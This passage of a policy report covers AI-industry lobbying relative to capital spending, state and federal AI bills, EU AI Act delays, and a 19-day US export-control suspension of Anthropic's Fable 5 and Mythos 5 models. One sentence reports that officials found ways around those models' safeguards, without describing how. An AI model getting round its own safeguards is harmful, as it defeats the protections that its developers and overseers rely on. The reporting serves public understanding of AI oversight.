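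It is less certain how much AI mattered to voters overall. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, because people can care about an issue and still vote for the party they would have chosen without it.

### Political spending and capital expenditure

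The four largest data-centre builders expect about $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. A narrow estimate of the industry's political spending is the eleven technology companies' lobbying, at its first-quarter rate of $80 million a year, plus Gage's $28 million for Leading the Future and its allies. A broad estimate is the $130 million that lobbyists earned from AI work in 2025 plus the $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups by September. The $180 million figure comes from *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law.

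Narrow: ($80 million + $28 million) ÷ $730 billion = **0.015 per cent**

Broad: ($130 million + $180 million) ÷ $730 billion = **0.042 per cent**

The four companies spend the larger sum on capital projects in less than four hours. The broad estimate is too high, because it includes Anthropic's donations to the other side and compares more than one year of political donations with a single year of investment. Counting only the AI part of capital expenditure, about $500 billion, would raise the range to 0.02 to 0.06 per cent.

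The companies could afford to spend much more. Leading the Future's unspent money suggests that they saw few useful ways to spend it, at least after the public turned against data centres. This fits the weak link between money and success that researchers found in earlier lobbying fights.

### What the industry disagrees about

Anthropic supports rules that it could follow while still growing, so its gifts do not make it an opponent of its own industry in the way that car makers became opponents of leaded petrol.

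A bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers shows the limits of its support for regulation. Politico published a leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Leading the Future's backers say that regulation protects established companies from competitors, as Stigler's theory predicts, and the leaked draft gives that claim some support.

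The split exists within companies as well as between them. OpenAI supports official testing before release, while its president helps fund the campaign against strict regulation. Employees of AI companies have given money to Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make the industry's donations "politically toxic".

### State laws and Europe

The industry has so far failed to win a federal law that overrides state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them. When the Senate was drafting a federal framework in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups urged its leaders to let states go further than Congress. By December 2026 none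 of the three main bills on frontier models would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

Companies had more success weakening state laws than stopping them. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

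In Europe, Airbus and other large companies that are customers of the AI industry helped it by asking for a pause in the EU's AI Act in July 2025. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This was a limited concession to frontier developers, because the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

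### How Anthropic lost its best models for 19 days

The strongest action against an AI company came from officials using powers they already had. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for a pre-release security review lasting up to a month. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that Anthropic offered to far fewer users because of its hacking abilities.

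On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, and both were offline that night. It probably had no quick way to check each customer's nationality.

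Anthropic objected more to how the government acted than to its power to block deployments. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said that the directive did not specify the security concern, and called the matter a "misunderstanding". It agreed that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

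Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust.

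The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

By the method used earlier for a safety review, delaying all of Anthropic's future models by 19 days would cost about 0.5 per cent of their value, or $5.6 billion to $7.2 billion at November's share price. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the order covered only two models. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue beat its forecast even though both models were offline for the last two and a half weeks of the quarter.

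The episode shows that officials can stop a valuable product within hours, without a new law and regardless of how much its maker has spent on lobbying. It also complicates the idea that rivalry between states protects AI from restraint, because a concern about national security, and about foreign users in particular, led to this restriction. But the order left Anthropic free to train new models, the source of most of the company's value.

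### The bills before Congress

Congress moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators did not expect that proposal or two other AI safety bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

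By early December members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
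| **Main requirement** | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Official approval before release | Government safety standards, before a company uses a model itself or sells it |
| **Further powers** | – | – | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm that models cause to third parties |

The MONITOR Act closely resembles the safety review that would put $40 billion to $230 billion at risk. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act could go much further, because it would let officials limit the growth of models' capabilities or the resources used to develop them. If officials used that power strictly and for a long time, the effect could approach that of a training cap, which might destroy more than $3.5 trillion.

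The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, though it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, most of it would not apply until the second half of 2028, and companies could build data centres and train models until then.

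### Two readings of the record

Supporters of restraint can argue that voters and officials have already acted against a very large industry. Local votes against data centres may affect the industry's plans more than anything Congress has done. Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to Hashim. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Despite Nvidia's enormous market value, members of both parties attacked its co-founder Jensen Huang in December over claims that a customer had diverted chips to China. Huang said he had not known.

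Hashim expects that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act. He thinks the industry's election losses will make members less afraid of its money, and that companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering the new Congress.

Sceptics can point out that no binding federal limit on frontier models has passed. In a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton argues that Congress spent years after the 2016 election debating social media without meaningfully regulating it. He adds that developers can respond to data-centre bans by building in other states or countries. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expect strong AI investment in 2027.

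On this view, the super PACs' defeats matter little, because a president has reason to protect an industry the economy depends on, even if no AI company gives him anything. The industry's low political spending is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with the companies having found that such spending achieves little.

Congress's failure to pass a limit does not settle the question either, because most campaigns to change federal policy fail. AI companies have had the same difficulty in trying to override state laws.

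A bill that reaches the president would be a better test. On the morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill. If he vetoed it, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override the veto.
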